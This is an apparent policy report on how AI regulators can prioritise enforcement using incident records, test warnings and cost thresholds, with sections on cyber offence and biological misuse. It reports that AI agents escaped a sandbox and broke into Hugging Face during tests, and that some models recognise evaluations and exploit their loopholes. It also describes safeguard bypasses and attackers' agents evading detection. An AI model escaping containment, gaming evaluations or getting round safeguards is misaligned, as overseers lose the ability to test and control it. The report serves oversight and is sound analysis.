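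A period without cases is much stronger evidence of low risk when the harm would normally be common. If criminals used a model for a particular fraud about 50 times a year, a month without a case would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. An office can therefore give a common harm lower priority when no cases appear, but it can't do the same for a rare one.

The calculation assumes that the annual risk stays the same, that one year does not affect the next, and that every disaster becomes known. The first assumption is badly wrong for frontier AI. Developers replace their models every few months, so a lack of disasters in 2024 is weak evidence about what a 2026 agent might do. If only the latest generation of models can cause a certain disaster, and it came out four months ago, the relevant record is four months long, which is too short to rule out much.

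Missing reports weaken the record further. If only half of all incidents become known, a harm that happens once every year still has a one in eight chance of going unreported for three years. Three years without a report therefore can't rule out even a yearly harm at 95% confidence. A mass-casualty attack is unlikely to go unnoticed, although an AI model's part in it might. Underreporting is a greater problem for smaller incidents and near misses, which could warn a regulator of something worse.

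### Incidents missing from the record

Official records of AI incidents can be incomplete, as events in the summer of 2026 showed. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the break-in fell outside the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident because no one had died or been injured and the agents had been taking part in a test. The law also did not cover the unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's systems that became public later.

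At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Outsiders will find this hard to check because the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The reports go to the legislature and the governor, possibly with redactions. Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* says the state's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027. If that report lists no critical incidents, it will not show that the year had no notable ones, because the best-known incident of 2026 did not qualify as critical.

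Voluntary disclosure fills only part of the gap. When KQED wrote about the break-in in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean that nothing had happened. Meta made its disclosure later. OpenAI also later published six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

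Outside investigations also have gaps. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, investigated the Hugging Face incident with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Their findings can explain a good deal about the agents' behaviour, but a regulator would have to ask OpenAI what its managers knew and when.

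News coverage can't make up for missing reports. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database draws on news stories, so it contains whatever journalists learned about and chose to publish. Hugging Face detected and announced a break-in to its systems before OpenAI traced the incident to its own tests, but when an incident is confined to a laboratory, there is no outside victim to announce it.

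Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI itself has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The most useful change would be to make near misses reportable even when they happen during a test and hurt nobody. Regulators would also need to know how much each developer tests. Five escapes in ten million agent runs suggest better control than two in ten thousand, but a simple count would make the first developer look like the higher priority for enforcement.

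### What a warning adds

Officials can combine a record without incidents with a warning by using Bayes' rule, which shows how far new evidence should change a belief. For example, a risk might be either 10% or 0.1% a year. An official with no idea which is right would give each a probability of 50%.

Two years then pass without a disaster. This would happen 81% of the time if the risk were high (0.9 × 0.9) and 99.8% of the time if it were low (0.999 × 0.999). The official's belief in the high risk becomes

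0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.998) ≈ 45%

Two quiet years have hardly changed the official's mind. Next, a laboratory test gives a warning. The test has a hit rate of 80%, so it gives a warning in 80% of cases where the risk is high, and it gives a false alarm in 20% of cases where the risk is low. The belief in the high risk rises to

(0.45 × 0.8) ÷ (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2) ≈ 76%

It would take about 13 more quiet years to bring the official's belief back to 45%. A clean result from the same test would have lowered it from 45% to 17%, so a good test can reassure a regulator much faster than waiting.

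The example assumes that only two levels of risk are possible, that the risk stays constant, that every disaster becomes known, and that the test's error rates are known and unrelated to the absence of known disasters. If only half of disasters became known, two years without a known disaster would lower the belief that the risk is at the higher level only to 47%.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the starting figure of 50% is invented. A sceptic might start at 1%, and the same evidence would raise that to only about 3%. No formula can settle which starting point is right. But the calculation shows that both officials should give the warning more weight than the quiet years, and they may still agree on what to do next.

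### When to discount a warning

The 80% hit rate and 20% false-alarm rate are generous. No one knows the error rates of most safety tests, because there are few disasters to check them against. A test may also measure something other than danger. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study that found many tests of whether AI systems are harmless mostly reflected general ability.

A warning is weak evidence if the test often gives one when there is no danger. If the false-alarm rate were 60% instead of 20%, the same warning would raise the official's belief from 45% to 52%, not 76%. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. This was a sensible precaution, but failure to rule out a risk reflects the limits of the test as much as the model's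 abilities. An official should ask what result would have cleared the model, and treat the warning with caution if the developer has no answer.

The author's interests also matter. A developer might exaggerate a danger to make its product sound powerful, as Virkkunen suggested, or play it down to avoid a delay. Critics and researchers have interests too. Casper and colleagues note that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 call for strong evidence had ties to for-profit companies, including Meta, that the statement did not disclose. A later version said that several had unlisted affiliations. This does not make their argument wrong, but it is a reason to seek confirmation from someone with different interests and to give extra weight to a finding that hurts the party reporting it.

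Repetition can make a single warning look like several. If two independent tests with the 80% and 20% error rates both gave warnings, the official's belief would rise to 93%. A second paper that used the same questions on the same model should add very little. Citations can mislead in the same way. Tran and colleagues found that a small group of organisations accounted for more than half of the self-citations in the comments they studied. Officials therefore need to trace claims to the original experiment before counting them.

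Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. This mainly weakens the evidence from clean results. If a model's ability to recognise the test cut the hit rate from 80% to 40%, a clean result would lower the official's belief from 45% to only 38%, rather than to 17% as in the original test. A warning would still raise it to 62%. Officials should therefore discount clean results more than warnings, instead of discounting all test results equally.

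Regulators could better estimate a test's error rates by asking an outside laboratory to train two models, one that hides a dangerous skill and one that lacks it, and measuring how often the developer's test tells them apart. They can also compare test results with records of the same model in ordinary use, where it is less likely to behave as if it were being tested.

### The probability at which action pays

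An official does not have to be confident that a disaster will happen before acting. Action is worthwhile if its cost is lower than the harm it can be expected to prevent, which gives this rule:

act if probability of the harm > cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

Suppose an inspection costs €2 million, including the developer's time, and would remove 10% of the risk of a disaster that would cause €10 billion of damage. The inspection is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster, over the period in which the inspection has an effect, is higher than €2 million ÷ (€10 billion × 0.1), which is 0.2%, or one in 500.

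The threshold rises quickly as the response becomes more expensive. The figures below are illustrative, and all refer to the same €10 billion disaster.

| Response | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | €50,000 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Inspection | €2 million | 10% | 0.2% |
| Delaying a release until safeguards improve | €300 million | 50% | 6% |

The two officials who disagreed about the starting probability can now compare decisions. Each combines the 10% and 0.1% risks according to how likely they think each one is:

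| Starting belief in the high risk | Annual risk after two quiet years | Annual risk after a warning as well |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

Both officials would send questions even before the warning. After it, both would pay for an inspection, although their estimates of the risk still differ by a factor of almost 20. Only the official who began at 50% would delay the release. Likewise, the two camps of writers mostly agree on gathering evidence but seriously disagree about restrictions.

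A shortage of staff can change the result. If the inspectors could instead prevent €20 million of documented fraud in the same time, the inspection's true cost is €22 million and the threshold rises to 2.2%. The first official would still inspect, but the sceptic would investigate the fraud. The case for putting documented harm first is therefore strongest when the same people could work on either problem and have a proven way to help existing victims.

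The rule also depends on guesses about the loss and the share of risk removed, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out. An inspection that removed 1% of the risk instead of 10% would need a probability above 2% to be worthwhile. A sum in euros also leaves out deaths, the loss of useful products and the value of being free to build them. Officials can still use the rule to see which guess their decision depends on. If an inspection looks worthwhile under every plausible guess, they don't need to argue about the exact probability.

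### Matching the response to the evidence

A regulator can respond to weak evidence with small, reversible steps and require stronger evidence for more burdensome ones. An expert's argument or a single doubtful test is enough to justify asking the developer in writing what it has tested and what it found. The developer holds most of the relevant data, so it is fair to expect an explanation if it thinks the warning is wrong. Answering is a modest burden and does not require the company to prove that its model is safe.

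A result from a sound test, or a near miss, justifies an inspection or an independent repeat of the test. The office should also ask for records from before and after the event, since warning signs may have appeared weeks earlier. California's officials would have to rely on subpoenas and the developer's cooperation.

Several independent warnings can justify an order that deals with the specific danger, such as limiting a risky feature to vetted users or disconnecting test systems from the internet. Withdrawing a model disrupts its users much more, so it should normally require documented severe harm, or strong evidence that such harm is close and that narrower measures would fail. As Baldwin and Black argued, officials may have to skip steps when a failure could be catastrophic. For example, officials could impose a temporary restriction before the full investigation.

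Enforcement decisions are easier to defend if the regulator has published its triggers in advance. Bommasani and colleagues propose a blueprint that links particular capabilities or demonstrated harms to particular policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a capability is can still agree on what should happen if it appears. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes a scale for loss of control that runs from normal operation at Level 0 to a fundamental compromise of control at Level 5. In 2025 the institute ran exercises that simulated a loss of control at a frontier laboratory, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. A regulator that adopted such a scale would also need to rehearse its own role.

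Any restriction based on a warning should expire, perhaps after 60 days, and the office should say which test or safeguard would lift it sooner. Without an end date, a mistaken restriction could last for years, because the absence of a disaster would look like proof that it was working.

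## Cyber offence: frequent incidents and measurable harm

For cyber offence, regulators have plenty of both documented harm and early warnings. Criminals and government spies already use AI models to break into computer systems, and government testers measure how well new models can do it. A regulator that started with cyber offence could find out within months whether its work was making a difference.

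### How well models attack test networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and would take a human professional about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

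That network was an easy target because the models started with access to it, no security staff defended it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while the company's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

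Zero Energy was still easier than a real attack because nobody was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what someone could do after stealing the model or getting round its safeguards, which is much more than an ordinary customer can do.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's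 trend by a wide margin. At this pace, a safeguard that an official approves in January may have to restrain a much more capable model by June. The exact pace is uncertain because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws first. In June it added about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

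Anthropic gave two main reasons for restricting access to Claude Mythos. The first, and the main concern in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), was that the model could turn software flaws into working attacks and link them into a complete break-in. Such skill used to be scarce, and Virkkunen put the grey-market price of a major flaw at over €1 million (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan*). The second reason, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Anthropic later offered the public a safer version, Claude Fable 5 (Built In, *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*).

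In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the scheme "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Epoch AI checked the claims against about fifteen public tests and concluded in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model was a major advance in building attacks from known flaws. Both could be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills.

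A regulator could settle part of this dispute by asking for the test results behind the decision. It would also want to know what rivals with similar models did. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first score on AISI's 32-step range within months, so one company's caution gains little time if its competitors are careless.

### Attacks by criminals and states

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how attackers used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The AI did 80–90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

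In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each from 0 to 100 on the threat the user posed, how much the model helped, and the actual or possible damage. The share that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most users (69%) had the model develop tools in preparation for an attack, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. The group behind that espionage campaign received the maximum score, although its range of techniques was ordinary. It stood out because it had built software that let the model run one stage after another by itself.

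These figures have weaknesses. Guru and colleagues work for the company whose product they studied, and they chose accounts with enough detail to analyse. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later, more damaging cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had AI agents rebuild its tools whenever security products detected them. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, stole over a terabyte of data from one technology provider. They also stole the data of about 200 organisations that were customers of a single software company, and AI agents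 did nearly all the work in that theft.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in that period. Its restrictions may have worked, but it may also have missed some misuse.

Evidence from victims does not depend on what developers choose to disclose. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Organisations in several sectors have reported incidents, and the attack software the NCSC sees most often was reportedly used in one at the European Commission.

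In the operations Anthropic described, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. The American state laws may therefore not cover such attacks, because they apply only to cyberattacks that AI carries out without human oversight.

### What an official can check

Access controls are a good starting point for inspections because they leave records. Anthropic, for example, exempts verified security professionals from some of its cyber safeguards. An inspector could check 50 approved applications to see how the company confirmed each person's identity, or have a tester apply under a false identity.

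The inspector should also ask how long a hospital or a volunteer software maintainer waits for approval. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), the European Commission complains that developers often do not explain who gets access or how, which may leave European authorities and infrastructure operators without tools they need. The Commission promised a blueprint by the end of 2026 with criteria for access, security conditions, and a plan for what to do if a developer or a foreign government cuts off Europeans' access. The blueprint will add no legal duties, so the AI Office can use it to frame questions but could not fine a developer merely for ignoring it.

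Regulators can easily measure monitoring by asking every developer how many days it took to notice each serious case of misuse. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Regulators can check developers' answers by having testers open accounts and attempt forbidden tasks. The number of accounts a company bans is a poor measure, since a fall could mean fewer criminals or worse detection.

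Neither control helps if someone steals the model weights. A thief could run the model privately and remove its safeguards, so the Zero Energy results would apply directly. Officials should therefore find out who can copy the weights and whether outside specialists have tested their security by trying to steal them. The AI Office's August requests for information covered this subject.

Developers can also warn defenders before attackers find the same flaws. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. A regulator could ask how long the oldest unreported flaw has been waiting, and whether the company tells security agencies what a new model can do before putting it on sale.

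### How much Moonshot's mitigation achieved

Some developers try to make the model itself less dangerous. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data, because anyone would be able to download the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

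| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the attack material left in | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered the new model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 57 points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, and criminals can download DeepSeek's model, which scores higher than the released one.

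AISI's tests also suggest that the released model kept much of the ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new cyber ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

The cuts were still worth making, and Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both scores. But a company could truthfully say it had reduced its new model's hacking ability by a tenth even if that model was still far more dangerous than its last one. A regulator should therefore ask for results for the new model with and without the mitigation, and for its predecessor.

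### Objections to putting cyber first

Defenders use the same models. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in about a month, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Two versions earlier, an older model had helped Mozilla find fewer than a tenth as many. If regulators slow the spread of such models, more flaws like these could remain for attackers to find.

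But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software. Anthropic said that most were still within the usual 90-day period and that it had probably not counted every patch, but several maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. The Commission concludes in its action plan that AI finds flaws faster than it helps repair them, which favours attackers. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of the NCSC also thinks attackers have the advantage, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely.

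The balance may change as repairs speed up. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). In the meantime, staged access can help. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. If users then need 30 days to install the update, an attacker who finds the flaw on the same day as the defender has 44 days to use it. Giving defenders a head start of about six weeks would close that gap, and a regulator can check whether a developer did so.

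A second objection is that the damage so far is modest. The cyber cases in Anthropic's reports involve espionage, theft and extortion, and companies can usually restore their systems. The NCSC also says that attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that give them no new capability, so the marginal risk may be smaller than it appears from the headlines.

However, some of this damage is permanent, since nobody can make 300,000 stolen identity records secret again. Fifty attacks a year that cost €2 million each also do as much expected damage as a 1% annual chance of a €10 billion disaster. The record up to August comes from weaker models than the ones that solved Zero Energy. The objection holds for severity, because nothing in these cases resembles the mass deaths that an engineered pathogen could cause.

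Security agencies already enforce cybersecurity rules, but they usually have no power over how an AI developer vets customers or guards its model weights. The AI Act gives the AI Office that power. The EU's other cybersecurity laws include the NIS2 Directive for 18 critical sectors, a separate regulation for finance, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply in full to software and hardware products from December 2027. These laws mostly bind the organisations that attackers target and the makers of the products those organisations use. A security agency can, for example, tell a hospital to update its software.

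The overlap is a reason for AI regulators to leave network defence to the agencies and use their knowledge. The action plan also includes an EU centre, planned for 2027, to evaluate models, including their cyber abilities. A separate testing platform, due by the end of 2026, will help defenders try out AI tools but will not check whether developers comply with the AI Act.

### How fast enforcement can learn

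Cyber offence is probably where a regulator can learn fastest whether safeguards work. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied come to about 70 a month. If criminals kept trying at that rate and a new safeguard stopped half of them, the difference would show within a month or two, because chance alone would rarely move a monthly count of 70 by more than about 16. Safeguards against a once-in-a-decade disaster can't be tested this way. The regulator would have to count successful misuse, using victims' reports and its own test accounts, because counting bans alone could be misleading.

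Much of what regulators learned would also apply to biological weapons, because the same identity checks, account monitoring and protection of model weights help keep a developer's model from people who want to build one. These safeguards help less against agents that break into outside systems without instruction, because no malicious customer is involved.

Regulators have only a short time to act on any one capability before open models match it. The NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs largely to ready-made attack software used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", meaning people who sell unauthorised access to closed models. A regulator can press developers to shut out the resellers, but people can run open models without an account. In July AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber offence. Checks on a leading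 closed model are therefore most valuable just before its release and in the first weeks afterwards.

This is a good reason to focus the first inspections on cyber, especially at the AI Office, where many safety staff already know the field. But it does little to justify keeping most of them on cyber, because the risk that is easiest to measure may not be the most harmful. An office could give a few specialists six months to check access, monitoring and weight security at the leading developers. If they found that a company took weeks to notice a stolen key, their colleagues could ask the company how quickly it would notice a customer seeking help with a pathogen.

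## Biological misuse: severe potential harm and few observed cases

By early December 2026, no one had publicly attributed a mass-casualty biological attack to help from AI. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reports that on 13 October the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the biological threat but said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred.

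A regulator therefore cannot judge biological misuse by counting victims, as it can with cyber offence. The case for putting biology first rests on how many people an engineered pathogen could kill, and on tests in which AI models gave novices knowledge that used to take years of training. The priority those tests justify depends on whether the knowledge helps in a real laboratory.

### Who has been asking for help

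The Anthropic report that described the year's cyber cases also covers five cases of worrying biological research. The users were working scientists in places where the company does not offer its service, and most had links to state programmes or institutions. Two projects involved making viruses more dangerous, one studied how viruses evade the immune system, and two dealt with toxins. All of this work could also serve medicine, and Anthropic does not claim that anyone intended harm.

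Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*), which goes further than the evidence. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

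People with openly violent aims also use chatbots. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots helped the plotters. Researchers use uplift studies to try to answer the separate question of whether such people could act on biological advice.

### How researchers measure uplift

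An uplift study compares people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. That comparison suits the American state laws, which exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere.

The cheapest way to test a model is to give it expert-level questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers practical problems in a virology laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on this test, even in their own specialities. But a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer.

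Zhang and colleagues gave eight sets of biology tasks to 57 novices, who spent up to 13 hours on the hardest. Novices using models outperformed experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

In red-team exercises, participants play the attacker and specialists grade their plans. In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between plans written with and without a model, but the models it used are long obsolete. In later exercises at Anthropic, participants with a model did notably better. Such studies have been small, some with only eight to ten participants. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a related test in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions, and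 the institute checked in a real laboratory that a selection of them would work.

Laboratory trials are the slowest method but the closest to the real risk. In the largest public trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without models for eight weeks in summer 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. The models ran without the safety filters that ordinary customers face. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without.

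That result does not show that models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They later combined the results of all the tasks to get the estimate in the last row below.

| Study | What novices did | Advantage with a model | Range of uncertainty |
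|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Answered questions and solved problems on a computer | 4.2 times the accuracy | 2.6–6.9 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan | 2.8–7.9 |
| Hong and colleagues | Carried out laboratory tasks | 1.4 times the success rate | 0.7–2.6 |

The three measures are not strictly comparable, but the advantage looks much smaller once people have to do the work by hand.

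### What "could not rule out" asks of a regulator

Anthropic was among the developers that added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices with biological misuse. It placed Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard partly because of its own trials with novices.

Under this approach, a developer adds safeguards unless the top of the estimated range falls below a limit. Suppose a company decides that a model must not double a novice's success rate. The best estimate from Active Site's trial is 1.4 times the success rate, but the range extends to 2.6 times, so the trial cannot rule out a doubling. If the limit were a tripling, the same results would not require the company to add safeguards. An official therefore needs to know which limit the company chose and whether it did so before seeing the results.

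More precise trials are expensive. At the completion rate of Active Site's internet group, a trial would need more than 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The results would also go out of date quickly. Active Site published its results eight months after its trial began, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models before the trial ended. A regulator can't reasonably demand a conclusive trial for every release, so it will usually have to rely on precautionary judgements.

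Anthropic's judgements have become more worrying since 2025. It now uses two levels: CB-1, for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher CB-2, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic says outright that the later Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, and is still somewhat uncertain in its judgement about CB-2. The uncertainty has therefore moved from whether models can help novices to whether they can help experts, and Active Site's trial included no experts.

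Once a company has said that it cannot rule out uplift, the regulator can check whether the company's safeguards work without first having to prove that the danger is real. A rival with an equally capable model and weaker safeguards should have to explain which test ruled out uplift for its model. That rival is a good candidate for the regulator's first request for information.

Precautions can also hinder legitimate research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift, but that the company wants to widen access because the model can also help someone develop a medical treatment. A regulator should ask how many legitimate requests the safeguards block, because a company under pressure from frustrated scientists may loosen them carelessly.

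### Safeguards an official can check

One common safeguard is a classifier, a program that scans a user's requests and a model's answers and blocks dangerous ones. The UK AI Security Institute has found a way round the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the effort required varies. Its experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Simple, widely known tricks still worked on some other recent systems. A small regulatory office could pay a specialist firm to repeat this measurement on each leading model, then look first at the models whose safeguards fail fastest.

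In one of Anthropic's five cases, its classifier kept a researcher working on bird flu away from the company's stronger models for weeks, and the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. But the classifier left most of the work in the next three cases unblocked, because Anthropic had designed it to keep known weapons from novices, and these cases involved trained scientists doing ambiguous research.

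In such cases the developer cannot tell the purpose from the question, so it has to know who is asking. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, and it restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. An inspector would make the same identity checks here as for cyber access. The inspector should also ask about services that keep no record of conversations, since one group of virologists reached Claude through such a service. Anthropic banned the accounts behind that service, but its operator returned within days and also rerouted biology questions to rival models with looser safeguards. One careful developer may therefore only move dangerous users to a careless one, which is a strong reason to inspect the careless developer first.

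Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The UK institute reports early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving benign ones, though it is unclear how precisely the method works. Moonshot excluded similar material on cyber offence, but this removed only about a sixth of its new model's gain in that area. An agent that can search the web may also find some of the excluded material. Officials should ask for test results with and without the excluded data, and with web access.

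Protecting model weights from theft matters as much for biological misuse as it does for cyber offence. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors", who are also the most able to steal it.

The AI Office could order a developer to adopt any of these measures, but California could not fine a company for lacking a classifier that the company never promised in its own framework.

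### The dispute, premise by premise

Those who would put biology first assume that a lack of information stops most would-be attackers. The computer-based studies partly support this assumption, because novices with models did far better on tasks that used to require an expert. Nearly 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

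Sceptics reply that laboratory work depends on practical skill, which people learn by doing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) is a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. It starts from the view that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person. Active Site's participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits that view.

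But the details of Active Site's trial weaken the sceptics' case. Growing cells depends heavily on manual skill, yet 55% of the people without models managed it, far more than the researchers had expected. Models were least helpful with DNA assembly, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, which are errors of knowledge. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a 2026 comparison with PhD biologists, found that leading models matched or beat the experts on well-documented procedures. Results were mixed on tasks that needed creativity, and no model could automate the whole process. The 2025 laboratory result is therefore much less reassuring about models of late 2026 than about those of 2025.

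The UK institute also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. Active Site found no link between greater use and better results. The institute has not published enough detail to explain the difference, so a regulator could ask it for the data.

A third disagreement is about which models matter. Biological design tools are specialised models, trained on data such as genetic sequences or protein structures, that propose new biological molecules. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* describes a comparable case in chemistry, where a drug-discovery model run in reverse generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The article adds that quite a few scientists think existing precautions are enough. Turning a digital design into a working weapon would also take much more work.

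An office that supervises general-purpose models may be watching the wrong companies if specialised biological tools are the greater danger. In 2024 the public health expert Tom Inglesby and colleagues called for US federal oversight of the most worrying biological models, including reviews before release. However, general-purpose and specialised models are becoming harder to separate. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that general agents can increasingly run specialised design tools by themselves, which lets more people use the tools and lets experts test many more designs. One of the researchers in Anthropic's cases used Claude to build a system for designing toxins. Even if a specialised tool falls outside the AI Act, the AI Office can ask the general agent's developer whether it tested the agent with that tool.

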